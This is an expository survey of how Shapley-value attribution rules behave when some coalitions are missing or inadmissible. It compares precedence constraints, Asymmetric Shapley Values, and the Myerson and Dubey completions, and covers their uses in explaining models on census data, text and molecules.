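Other authors replace symmetry with a stronger condition. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern, for example, use one based on a player's "hierarchical strength" within the admissible orders.

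#### Authors disagree about who is null

A different game on the path has value 1 only when all three players are present. Player 2 could add value only by joining players 1 and 3, but the coalition {1, 3} is excluded. Player 2 is therefore null under Hellman and Peretz's definition, and every choice of t gives the shares (1/2, 0, 1/2), even though the group cannot reach the value 1 without player 2.

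Hellman and Peretz report a similar case in which a hub is linked to at least three outer players and a coalition earns 1 if it contains a majority of the players. The hub gets 0 because it has to arrive first or second to connect the others, which is too early to complete a majority. They explain that in the classical theory, averaging the gains from a player's arrivals is the same as averaging the losses from that player's departures, but this equivalence fails here. The hub can join early but cannot leave while two or more others remain, so the rule never counts the loss its departure would cause.

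*Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) defines null players more narrowly. A player is null only if every admissible coalition containing that player has a dividend of 0. Any player who is null in this sense is also null for Hellman and Peretz, but the reverse is not always true. In the game above, N has a dividend of 1, so player 2 is not null under this definition.

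Forré and Jansma find that the classical axioms do not determine a unique rule for general hierarchies of coalitions, and they use three other axioms. First, the rule must be linear. Second, removing a coalition with a dividend of 0 must not change any player's share, provided the links through it are kept. Third, if no intermediate coalitions remain between the players and the coalitions they form, the rule must divide each dividend in proportion to the number of links from each player.

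These axioms determine a unique rule. The rule divides the dividend of a coalition T using a diagram that links each admissible coalition to the next larger ones that contain it. Player i receives the fraction of all upward paths from single players to T that start at {i}. When every coalition is admissible, each member of T has (|T| − 1)! paths, so the division is equal and the rule reproduces the Shapley value. On the path 1–2–3, four paths lead to N. Two start at {2}, one through {1, 2} and the other through {2, 3}, and one starts at each of {1} and {3}. Player 2 now gets 1/2 instead of 0.

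What the axioms determine can also depend on how the missing worths are filled in. *A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (Černý, 2025) compares three rules for families in which the overlap of any two admissible coalitions is also admissible. Each rule fills in the missing worths differently and then takes the ordinary Shapley value of the completed game. All three satisfy efficiency and additivity, and each has its own uniqueness theorem. But each theorem applies the null player and equal treatment axioms only to games completed by its own rule, so a player can be null under one rule and not under another.

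For the game that pays 1 only when all three players on the path are present, the approaches give these shares:

| Approach | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman and Peretz | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Černý: {1, 3} gets the worth of N, the smallest admissible coalition containing it | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Černý: {1, 3} and N get equal dividends | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| Černý: {1, 3} gets a dividend of 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
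| Forré and Jansma | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All these rules give the Shapley value when no coalition is missing, so when some coalitions are missing, an analyst can't use that agreement to choose among the rules.

Forré and Jansma give another example of such a disagreement. Each of three players earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, and all three earn 7. The coalitions {1, 3} and {2, 3} are inadmissible. Since {1, 2} earns no more than its members do separately, its dividend is 0, and Forré and Jansma's rule gives each player 7/3. An earlier rule by Faigle and colleagues averages over every sequence of admissible coalitions from ∅ to N into which no other admissible coalition can be inserted. In one of these sequences, player 3 arrives first and players 1 and 2 then join together. This rule gives 5/3 each to players 1 and 2 and 11/3 to player 3. Under Hellman and Peretz's axioms, player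 3 can only arrive last, so players 1 and 2 get 1 each and player 3 gets the remaining 5.

Forré and Jansma argue that the players have equal bargaining power and that a coalition which adds nothing should not change the division. This argument is persuasive if dividends measure everything that matters about a coalition, but less so if the order of arrival matters in itself, because including {1, 2} then means that players 1 and 2 can cooperate before player 3 arrives.

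### When the grand coalition is missing

The efficiency axiom requires the players' values to sum to v(N), the value of the grand coalition. *Probabilistic Values for Simplicial Complexes* (Martino, 2020) studies simplicial complexes, which are families in which every subset of an admissible coalition is also admissible. The grand coalition may be inadmissible in such a family, in which case v(N) does not exist.

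Martino defines a player's share using only the coalitions that the player can join. Each possible size of coalition gets the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. If all subsets are admissible, this gives the ordinary Shapley value. Suppose instead that only the single players, {1, 2} and {2, 3} are admissible, along with ∅. Player 1 can join ∅ or {2}, while player 2 can join ∅, {1} or {3}, so

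φ₁ = ½·v({1}) + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½·v({2}) + ¼·[v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + ¼·[v({2, 3}) − v({3})]

If {1, 2} is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 0. They add up to 3/4, which is not the worth of any coalition.

Martino replaces the efficiency axiom with a formula for what the shares should add up to, and shows that the axioms characterise the rule only if every player can join the same number of coalitions of each size. The example fails this condition because player 2 has more partners than the others. The condition would hold if all three pairs were admissible, and the shares would then add up to half the total worth of the pairs. Martino concedes that the formula may look artificial, but thinks the same is true of any efficiency condition.

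*Cooperative Games on Simplicial Complexes* (Martino, 2020) defines the total as an expected payoff. Each maximal admissible coalition forms with some probability, and a player's share is the probability-weighted average of their ordinary Shapley values in those coalitions. The axioms characterise this rule only if all maximal coalitions have the same size, and someone still has to supply the probabilities.

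Martino's example is a shop that advertises through six channels. Its marketing team can count the customers won by combinations within one group (Facebook, a market stand and flyers) or within another (Facebook, television, email and search advertising), but not by other combinations. Martino excludes the untracked combinations because entering 0 for them could make a larger set of channels appear to win fewer customers than a smaller one. The excluded coalitions can still form and have real worths, but those worths are unknown.

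Families in which every subset of an admissible coalition is also admissible are of little use for explaining a single prediction. The grand coalition N is the input being explained, and its worth is the model's prediction, so N is admissible. Every coalition is a subset of N, so none is missing.

### Uniqueness for explanations

Lundberg and Lee stated their uniqueness claim for explanation methods, which take a model and an input rather than a game, as the rules so far do. They required the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with no features present, and required missing features to get 0. They also required consistency: if a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution must be too. They claimed that consistency makes a separate symmetry axiom unnecessary.

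*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), an Amsterdam bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg, disproves that claim with a method that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each one with the resulting drop in output. Suppose a model returns 3 with two features present, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 2, and then removing feature 2 lowers it by 1. The attributions are therefore 2 and 1, even though the features are interchangeable. The method still meets all of Lundberg and Lee's other conditions.

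Van Batenburg's corrected theorem restores the symmetry axiom and applies symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input being explained. The proof turns models into games and uses Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, which characterises the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a condition much like consistency.

Van Batenburg assumes that each subset of the present features corresponds to a different input. One can then turn any game back into a model whose output on each of those inputs is the worth of the corresponding coalition. This construction fails if a subset has no input. It also fails in a harmless case, when an absent feature's replacement value equals its value in x, because the input is then the same with or without that feature.

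The theorem covers methods that turn each coalition into one input, such as replacing absent features with a fixed baseline. As stated, it does not cover the marginal and conditional value functions, which average a model's outputs over many inputs. The proof allows any input the model accepts, including hybrid inputs that could never occur in the real world, so an analyst who rejects such inputs cannot use the theorem to justify the resulting attributions.

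## Restricting the order in which features enter

When coalitions are missing, Shapley's axioms often do not determine how much weight each remaining order of arrival should get. Knowing why the coalitions are missing can narrow the choice. If some features make sense only once others are known, an analyst can let each feature enter only after those it depends on, a rule game theorists call a precedence constraint, and then average the feature's marginal contributions over the orders that satisfy it.

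For example, the week of a pregnancy would enter only after the feature that records whether the person is pregnant. A coalition is then admissible if it contains every feature its members depend on. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) notes that the union and intersection of two admissible coalitions are also admissible. Every admissible coalition occurs in some admissible order, so at least one rule always satisfies the axioms.

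Precedence constraints also suit interaction columns, since they can require x₁x₂ to enter after x₁ and x₂. They do not help with one-hot codes. Neither the "red" column nor the "green" column depends on the other, and requiring "green" to enter after "red" would still allow a coalition that contains "red" without "green".

### Faigle and Kern's value

Suppose feature 1 must precede feature 2, while feature 3 can enter at any time. The admissible orders are (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The only relabelling of the features that preserves the admissible family is the one that changes nothing, so the symmetry axiom imposes no restriction. Any probabilities on the three orders give a rule that satisfies all four axioms, much as on the path 1–2–3.

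In 1992 Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed giving every admissible order the same probability. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, call the result the precedence Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = (1 / number of admissible orders) · Σ over admissible orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

As before, P is the set of players who come before i.

Faigle and Kern's uniqueness theorem keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, but replaces symmetry with hierarchical strength. A player's hierarchical strength in an admissible coalition T is the fraction of admissible orders in which that player is the last member of T to enter. The axiom requires the members of T to share the value of the unanimity game u_T in proportion to their strengths. In the example, feature 3 enters after feature 1 in two of the three orders, so in the game that is worth 1 when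 both are present, feature 1 receives 1/3 and feature 3 receives 2/3.

The proof follows the classical one, but uses hierarchical strength instead of symmetry to divide the value of each unanimity game among the members of its coalition T. Without precedence constraints, each member of T comes last among the members of T in 1/|T| of the orders, so the rule becomes the ordinary Shapley value.

Hierarchical strength is a less persuasive starting point than symmetry. People may accept that interchangeable players deserve equal shares before they see any formula. But hierarchical strength sets the shares in every unanimity game by counting the same equally likely orders that the value averages over, so the theorem gives no independent reason to weight those orders equally.

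### Two features and one order

If there are only two features and 1 must precede 2, a single order remains. With v(∅) = 0, the attributions are

φ₁ = v({1}) and φ₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}).

The worth of {2} does not appear, so it need not be defined. Suppose a model outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1. If instead either feature alone is enough for an output of 1, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. The ordinary Shapley value splits the credit equally in both cases.

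These attributions measure what each feature added to what was already known. Whether that is useful depends on why someone wants the explanation. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants who have both a degree and a professional job, and absent features take their values from an applicant with neither. If the degree has to enter first, the job gets all the credit for an approval. This would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what the decision depended on, because the model would have refused the loan without the degree. If either qualification were enough for approval, the degree would get all the credit, which may suit someone looking for the earliest cause of the approval.

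The restriction also does not improve the worths of the coalitions that remain. For example, it removes the coalition with only the week of pregnancy but keeps the one with only the fact of being pregnant. If the analyst fills in the week for that coalition from a randomly chosen person, the result will often be a pregnant person with no week of pregnancy.

### Players whom others need

When both features are needed, feature 1 is a null player and gets 0, even though feature 2 could not have entered without it. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, object that the axiom does not account for this kind of help. They call a null player irrelevant only if every player that depends on it, directly or through others, is also null. Their weaker axiom requires a share of 0 only for irrelevant players.

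They also require that removing irrelevant players leave everyone else's share unchanged, and Faigle and Kern's value violates this requirement. In their example, tasks 1 and 2 must precede task 3, and task 2 must precede task 4. The group earns 1 once tasks 1, 2 and 4 are complete. Of the five admissible orders, four complete task 4 last among these three tasks and one completes task 1 last, so tasks 1 to 4 receive shares of 1/5, 0, 0 and 4/5. Task 3 is irrelevant, but removing it leaves three orders and changes the shares of tasks 1 and 4 to 1/3 and 2/3. Because task 3 must follow task 1, including it increases the proportion of orders in which task 1 comes early.

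This effect can bring a player's share arbitrarily close to 0. In a game from Algaba and van den Brink, players 1 and 2 together earn 1, and a chain of irrelevant players can enter only after player 1. With m players in total, player 1 gets 1/m and player 2 gets the rest. Someone could push feature 1's attribution towards 0 in the same way by adding columns that depend on feature 1 and never change any worth.

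Algaba and colleagues propose a "hierarchical solution", which divides each coalition's dividend by counting only the orders of that coalition's members. In the task example it gives 1/3, 0, 0 and 2/3, with or without task 3. Task 2 still gets nothing, although the group can earn nothing without it. The weaker axiom would allow task 2 a positive share, but the hierarchical solution rewards players for entering last, which task 2 can never do when task 4 is in the coalition.

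Other measures of a player's power exist, each with its own uniqueness theorem. If all members of a coalition had equal power, for example, tasks 1, 2 and 4 would get 1/3 each, and two features that were both needed would get 1/2 each. The theorems do not help an analyst choose between these measures.

### Asymmetric Shapley Values

Frye and colleagues restrict the order of features for a different reason. Under the symmetry axiom, two features that carry identical information about a prediction must share the credit equally, even if one is known to cause the other. Frye and colleagues drop this axiom and let the analyst assign any probabilities to the orders. They call the results Asymmetric Shapley Values.

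Frye and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the probabilities. The distal approach gives equal probability to all orders in which known causes precede their effects, which is Faigle and Kern's value with causal knowledge as the precedence constraints. The proximate approach puts effects before causes. According to Frye and colleagues, Asymmetric Shapley Values uniquely satisfy the three remaining axioms, but these values are a family of rules, one for each choice of probabilities.

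A causal order excludes coalitions that may be meaningful. For example, someone can know a person's occupation without knowing their sex, and the conditional value function, which Frye and colleagues assume, assigns a worth to the coalition that includes occupation but not sex. The distal approach leaves this coalition out because of the question the approach is meant to answer, not because the coalition's worth is undefined.

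Frye and colleagues tested the distal approach on census data. They trained a neural network to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for always guessing the larger class. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. They averaged the attributions over the test data so that each feature's average measured its contribution to the model's accuracy.

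Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at roughly 3 percent of the accuracy. Both calculations used the conditional value function, so the difference came from the order alone. Sex helps to predict marital status, household role, occupation and working hours, so when it enters before them, it gets credit for everything it reveals about them. The result shows that sex predicts income well by itself, but not that the network relied on the sex column.

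Frye and colleagues reversed the causal order to look for discrimination. They simulated two university admissions datasets in which men were admitted more often than women. In the first, 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women were admitted, and the gap arose entirely because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, and men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. When department had to enter before gender, gender's attribution was close to zero for the first dataset but not for the second, where gender still helped to predict admission once the department was known. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the datasets, because gender generally gets some credit in both.

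*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that restricting the order makes no difference with the marginal value function. This is true if the features' effects on the output add up, since each feature's marginal contribution is then the same in every order. It is false for a model that multiplies two features. If they are independent with mean 0 and the explained input is (1, 1), the marginal worths are 0 for ∅, {1} and {2}, and 1 for {1, 2}, so whichever feature enters second gets all the credit.

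### Unequal weights on the admissible orders

Faigle and Kern treat all admissible orders alike, but an analyst may trust some features less than others and prefer to add those later. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine precedence constraints with a positive weight λᵢ for each player. They construct an order backwards from its last position. Let Sₜ be the set of the first t players, and call a member of Sₜ eligible if no other member depends on it. Only an eligible player can be in position t. The probability of an admissible order π is proportional to

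Π over t = 1, …, n of [ λ(πₜ) · m(Sₜ) / Σ of λ(k) over all eligible k in Sₜ ]

Here πₜ is the player in position t and m(Sₜ) is the number of eligible players. A larger weight makes a player more likely to enter late. The factor m(Sₜ) ensures that equal weights give equal probabilities. The earlier example, in which feature 1 must precede feature 2, shows its effect:

| Order | Equal weights | Equal weights, without the factor m(Sₜ) | λ₃ = 2, other weights 1 |
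|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Robert Weber proved that any rule satisfying efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity averages marginal contributions over some probability distribution on orders. Lee and colleagues add to these an axiom called maximal support, which restricts the distribution to admissible orders. In the unanimity game of an admissible coalition, the axiom assigns 0 to any member on whom another member depends. It therefore requires the disputed result of the two-feature case, that the first feature gets nothing when both are needed.

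The second group of conditions concerns the probabilities. The distribution must be a product of factors, one for each position, in which the odds between two eligible players equal the ratio of their weights. Equal weights must make all admissible orders equally likely. Only the formula above meets these conditions. They are reasonable if one wants to recover Faigle and Kern's value and an older weighted Shapley value as special cases, but they do not determine which weights are fair.

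Lee and colleagues returned to the census data, using 45,222 people and the same 12 features. They compared Frye and colleagues' two-block ordering with a more detailed one, in which education precedes occupation and marital status precedes household role. The attributions changed noticeably, although the model, the worths and the equal weights stayed the same.

They then varied one feature's weight at a time between 1/256 and 256. Age, sex and race received lower attributions when they entered later, while native country, household role and occupation received higher ones. The attribution of capital gains fell and then rose as that feature entered later. Capital gains contributed most, about 0.020, when capital losses were already present and marital status was not. The feature contributed least, about 0.017, when marital status was present and capital losses were not. At equal weights,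 this second situation was ten times as common as the first. Changing the weight changed how often each situation occurred.

These constraints are absolute, and they cannot form a cycle. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), violating a constraint only makes an order less likely. Each preference that i should precede j has a strength ωᵢⱼ, and V(π) is the total strength of the preferences that the order π violates. If all players have equal weights, the probability of π is proportional to exp(−β·V(π)), where β ≥ 0 sets the size of the penalty. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Shapley value. As β grows, the result approaches Faigle and Kern's value if the preferences contain no cycle.

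For two features with ω₁₂ = 1, the order 2, 1 has a probability of 27 percent at β = 1 and 0.7 percent at β = 5. The probability never reaches zero, so the calculation always requires the worth of {2}. The generalised version therefore works when preferences about order are uncertain or conflicting, but not when the worth of some coalitions is undefined. This is why its axioms leave out maximal support.

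The size of the penalty can change the values a lot. Lee, Tang and colleagues valued the contributions of 20 language models to a combined system, using people's votes between pairs of models as the preferences. GPT-4's value rose from 1.26 with no penalty to 6.85 at β = 32. They conclude that the evaluator has to choose the size of the penalty and should report how the values change with it.

### Exact computation

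Restricting the order can also make attributions easier to compute. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, study data in which one parent feature influences all the others, and the others are independent once the parent's value is known. Computing ordinary Shapley values with the conditional value function is intractable for such data, even for models that use a single feature. If the parent must enter first, the remaining calculation involves only independent features, so an efficient algorithm exists for decision trees and every other class of models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute with independent features.

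For other causal structures, Companeetz and colleagues group together all orders in which the same features precede the feature of interest, because its marginal contribution is the same in each. A feature's causes always precede it and its effects always follow it, so the groups differ only in which of the other features precede it. In a simplified version of a standard test network called Child, about 740 billion admissible orders fall into about 2,000 groups per feature on average. When the causal graph is a tree with l leaves and depth h, there are at most hˡ + 1 groups, which can still be large if the tree has many branches. The alternative is to sample orders at random, and 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8 percent on the Child network.

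### Who supplies the order

None of these methods derives the order from the model. Users of *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes Asymmetric Shapley Values, must specify it themselves, but can leave features within a group unordered. Frye and colleagues advise including only causal relations that a domain expert has verified, and warn that incorrect relations would cancel the method's benefits. Companeetz and colleagues take the order from the network that describes the data's probabilities, but caution that its arrows need not represent causes.

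Lee and colleagues obtained their detailed census ordering by asking ChatGPT to assess the two-block version. The reply listed 26 relations, which they used without claiming they were causal. The list dropped some of the original constraints; for example, race no longer had to precede marital status.

With two features, the cost of a mistake is easy to calculate. Reversing the order changes feature 1's attribution from v({1}) to v({1, 2}) − v({2}), a difference of

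v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

This is the dividend of {1, 2}. Feature 2's attribution changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A wrong order therefore doesn't change the attributions if the worth of the two features together is the sum of their separate worths, but it can transfer all the credit from one to the other if both features are needed or if either is enough. With the conditional value function, this happens when two features duplicate each other, because whichever enters first gets all the credit.

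Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by adding or deleting single relations in their census ordering. Most changes shifted the list of attributions by less than 5 percent of its overall size, but a few had a much larger effect. They recommend this test for finding the relations that most need checking. The test measures how much the attributions depend on a relation, but not whether the relation is true.

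Even a correct causal order can give odd results when the features are effects of the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that Asymmetric Shapley Values treat intermediate variables differently in this case than when the features are causes. Suppose smoking causes lung damage, which causes a disease. Smoking enters first and gets credit for all the information it provides about the disease. Now suppose an infection causes inflammation, which causes fever, and a model predicts the infection from the two symptoms. Inflammation enters first, so fever gets no credit if it adds no further information about the infection, even if it would predict the infection well by itself.

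Time provides an order that is hard to dispute. Frye and colleagues explained a model that detected epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as 178 successive readings, and let the readings enter chronologically. The attributions fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 readings, while ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole second. The ordinary values used the marginal value function, so the order may not explain the entire difference. The cumulative attributions closely matched the accuracy of separate models trained on only the earliest readings, so they measured what each reading added to those before it. But each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, and no part of it was systematically more informative than the rest, so the first readings got most of the credit because they entered first.

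## Assigning worths to excluded coalitions, or merging features

An analyst who doesn't want to choose weights for the admissible orders can instead restore a full game, either by assigning a worth to every excluded coalition or by merging several features into one player so that the excluded coalitions no longer exist. Shapley's axioms then determine a unique division again, but the division depends on the worths the analyst assigned or the features the analyst merged.

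### Myerson's rule

In Myerson's games the players are the nodes of a graph, and a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its connected parts:

v_G(S) = Σ of v(C) over the connected parts C of S

The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value of the completed game v_G. On the path 1–2–3, only {1, 3} lacks a worth, and it gets v({1}) + v({3}). In the game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both players 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, this sum is 0, so the Myerson value is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Averaging equally over the four admissible orders gave (3/4, 1/4, 0).

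The results differ because completing the game restores the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2, and player 2 completes the pair in both. No other worth for {1, 3} would remove the difference, because if {1, 3} is worth z, the Shapley value is (1/2 + z/6, 1/2 − z/3, z/6), which gives player 3 nothing only when z = 0.

Myerson proved that this is the only rule that meets two conditions. The members of each connected part of the graph must share exactly what that part is worth, and deleting a link must change the shares of the two players it joins by the same amount. On the path, we can use these conditions to work out the shares by adding links one at a time. With no links, everyone gets 0. With only the link 1–2, players 1 and 2 gain equally and have 1 to share, so each gets 1/2. With only the link 2–3, there is nothing to share, so everyone still gets 0. Adding the link 1–2 to that graph changes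 the shares of players 1 and 2 equally from 0, so their shares on the full path are equal. Adding the link 2–3 to the graph with only 1–2 changes the shares of players 2 and 3 equally from 1/2 and 0, so player 2's share exceeds player 3's by 1/2. The shares add up to 1, so they must be (1/2, 1/2, 0).

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, doubt that equal losses are realistic. Suppose the word "quite" is linked to the rest of a sentence only through "good". Cutting that link isolates "quite", which is neutral by itself, while "good" remains positive and keeps its other links. They expect "quite" to lose much more than "good".

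The empty coalition is worth the model's average prediction, so the analyst has to subtract that average from every worth before applying the rule to features. Otherwise the sum for {1, 3} would count the average twice.

### When distant features interact

As Dubey points out, Myerson started from a game in which every coalition already had a worth, and used the graph to turn it into another full game. Similarly, a model returns an output for {1, 3} once the analyst fills in feature 2, and Myerson's rule replaces that output with the sum of the worths of {1} and {3}.

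The sum can be badly wrong. Suppose a model multiplies features 1 and 3 and ignores feature 2, the explained input is (1, 1, 1), and absent features become 0. Running the model on {1, 3} gives 1, but Myerson's rule gives 0. The ordinary Shapley value is (1/2, 0, 1/2), while the Myerson value is 1/3 for each feature, including feature 2. Hellman and Peretz's axioms give the ordinary Shapley value here without using any worth for {1, 3}.

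On any path, the Myerson value counts an interaction between two distant features only when every feature between them is also present, and it splits the credit equally among all of these features. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from a film review, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". If a model responded only to the combination of "not" and "entertaining", each of those words would deserve half the credit. The Myerson value would give a quarter each to "not", "heartwarming", "or" and "entertaining".

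If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature or two neighbouring ones, and absent features take fixed baseline values, then the worth of a disconnected coalition already equals the sum of the worths of its connected parts. The Myerson and Shapley values are therefore equal, and the rule's only effect is that disconnected coalitions need not be evaluated.

### Dubey's facilities

Myerson's rule adds up the worths of a coalition's connected parts, and it always counts a single player as connected. It therefore cannot assign a worth to an excluded coalition of one player, such as the "red" column alone. Dubey's construction, which splits the fixed cost of each facility equally among its users, does not require single players to be admissible. But when some coalitions are missing, the full set of each facility's users must be admissible.

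Dubey illustrates this with five political parties, a to e, arranged from left to right. Party a can work only with b, and e only with d, while b and d need c as an intermediary. The admissible coalitions are {a, b}, {b, c, d} and {d, e}, with costs of 18, 22 and 16. (Dubey writes costs as negative numbers.) There is one facility for each coalition, with costs k₁, k₂ and k₃, and a coalition pays for every facility that any of its members uses:

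- {a, b} uses the first two, so k₁ + k₂ = 18.
- {b, c, d} uses all three, so k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 22.
- {d, e} uses the last two, so k₂ + k₃ = 16.

The solution is k₁ = 6, k₂ = 12 and k₃ = 4. Party b pays half of the first cost and a third of the second, which comes to 7.

| | a | b | c | d | e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's shares | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| Shapley value with 0 for every missing cost | −0.73 | 1.10 | −0.40 | 0.93 | −0.90 | 0 |

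Assigning a cost of 0 to every excluded coalition fails because the grand coalition is excluded. There is then no total cost to divide, and three of the parties would receive money. The facilities determine a cost for every coalition, such as 6 for party a alone and 22 for all five. With these costs, the ordinary Shapley value equals Dubey's shares.

The method works only for some families. For each admissible S, let w_S be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it shares at least one member with S and 0 otherwise. A facility with users S and a cost of 1 creates this game. A family has full span if every game on it can be written as a combination of these games in exactly one way. Dubey proves that a family has full span if and only if every game on it has a representation and all representations of the same game give the same shares.

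The path lacks full span, because

w_{2} − w_{1,2} − w_{2,3} + w_{1,2,3} = 0

on every admissible coalition. On {2}, for example, all four games equal 1 and cancel. On {1} and {1, 2, 3} they also cancel. Only on the excluded coalition {1, 3} does the combination differ from 0, where it equals −1.

An analyst can therefore add t times this combination to a representation without changing any admissible worth. In the game where a coalition is worth 1 when it contains players 1 and 2, this changes the shares from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/2 − t/6, 1/2 + t/3, −t/6), for any t. The game where a coalition is worth 1 only when it contains all three players has no representation. Precedence constraints cause the same problem. If feature 1 must precede feature 2, the admissible coalitions {1} and {1, 2} both contain feature 1, so a facility that only feature 1 uses and one that both features use give every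 admissible coalition the same worth.

Full span holds whenever N is admissible and the complement of every other admissible coalition is also admissible. The one-hot family meets this condition because its nonempty coalitions are {size}, {"red", "green"} and N. Dubey avoids the contradiction that Shapley's axioms produce there by counting a player as null only if adding that player never changes a coalition's worth or whether it is admissible.

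For the model that outputs 1 only for large green items, the worths are 0, 0 and 1, and Dubey's shares are 2/3 for size and 1/6 for each colour column. If colour needed three columns instead of two, size would get 3/4, although nothing about size or colour had changed. Splitting dividends equally would give 1/3 to each of the original three columns.

Dubey rejects equal splitting of dividends because the members of a coalition are often not interchangeable when other coalitions are missing, whereas a facility costs the same whoever uses it. Symmetry, linearity and his null player condition do not determine the rule in general, so the rule depends on this intuition about facilities. The intuition is persuasive for runways or shared offices but weaker for a prediction model, which has no facilities. The large green item even requires a facility with a cost of −1.

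### Keeping several possible completions

A different approach treats the missing worths as unknown and considers every full game that agrees with the known ones. Bok and Černý (2021), in *1-convex extensions of partially defined cooperative games and the average value*, trace it to work by Willson in 1993. They consider only 1-convex games, which are defined using the amount each player adds by joining the grand coalition last. These amounts must add up to at least v(N), and if everyone outside a coalition receives their amount from v(N), what is left must be at least that coalition's worth.

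On the path, when players 1 and 2 together earn 1, the last-place amounts are 1, 1 − z and 0, where z is the worth of {1, 3}. For the game to be 1-convex, these amounts must add up to at least 1, so z ≤ 1. Giving players 1 and 2 their amounts must also leave player 3 at least the 0 it can earn alone. The remainder is z − 1, so z ≥ 1. The only 1-convex completion therefore sets z = 1. The game is then Shapley's glove market, with shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Player 3 gets a sixth of the total even though its arrival adds nothing to any admissible coalition.

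### Uses on text and molecules

C-Shapley, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies Myerson's rule to the words of a sentence. They note that the ordinary Shapley value would run the model on fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which rarely occur in real text and may make no sense. C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words:

φᵢ = Σ over runs U that contain word i of [ 2 / ((|U| + 2)(|U| + 1)|U|) ] · [ v(U) − v(U∖{i}) ]

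The weight is the probability that word i completes exactly the run U when words arrive in random order. This happens when the other words of U arrive before i and the two words bordering U arrive after it. A run at the end of a sentence has only one bordering word, so its weight should be larger. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the published formula omits this. For the first word of a three-word sentence, the printed weights are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30, which add up to 0.45. The correct weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

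Chen and colleagues treat C-Shapley mainly as an approximation to the ordinary Shapley value. They prove that the expected error is at most 6ε, where ε limits how strongly a word depends on words outside its run once the words inside are known. This result uses true conditional probabilities, but their experiments replace absent words with padding, so removing "It not heartwarming" from the calculation still leaves inputs made up of a few words and a lot of padding.

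They tested the methods on three text classifiers, giving each method the same number of model evaluations, and measured how far the predicted class's log-odds fell after masking the top-ranked words. C-Shapley clearly did best on questions from Yahoo! Answers and beat the existing methods on news articles. On film reviews it did slightly worse than their other method, L-Shapley, which uses all subsets of nearby words. The test shows whether a method finds words whose removal matters, which is useful, but it does not show whether the method correctly divides credit among words that matter jointly.

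Graphs arise more naturally for molecules, whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are links. GStarX explains graph neural networks, which make predictions by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. Because of their objection to equal losses, Zhang and colleagues use a value by Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro instead of Myerson's. It repeatedly adds to each connected coalition's worth a fraction τ of the surplus from cooperating with each neighbour j:

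v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j})

A disconnected coalition's worth is the sum of the worths of its connected parts. The worths eventually converge, and each player's share is the final worth of that player alone. On the path, if only the coalition of all three players has any worth, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Forré and Jansma's rule gives the same shares, whereas Myerson's gives each player 1/3.

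Zhang and colleagues motivate this with a sentence describing a film as "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". The ordinary Shapley value includes coalitions that contain "not" and "good" without "bad", which reduces the credit for "good". In their graph of the sentence, "not" connects to "good" only through "bad", so GStarX never treats "not good" as a unit. GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 for a method based on the Shapley value. The result depends on the parser used to produce the links.

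GStarX scored highest on four of six datasets, with an average of 0.573 against 0.557 for SubgraphX, the best of the methods based on the Shapley value. The score combines how much the prediction falls when the selected nodes are removed with how well it is preserved when only those nodes are kept. But SubgraphX can select only connected groups of nodes, so some of the gap may come from how the methods select nodes rather than how they divide credit. For one molecule, GStarX did best by selecting only the nitro groups' oxygen atoms, which are not bonded to each other.

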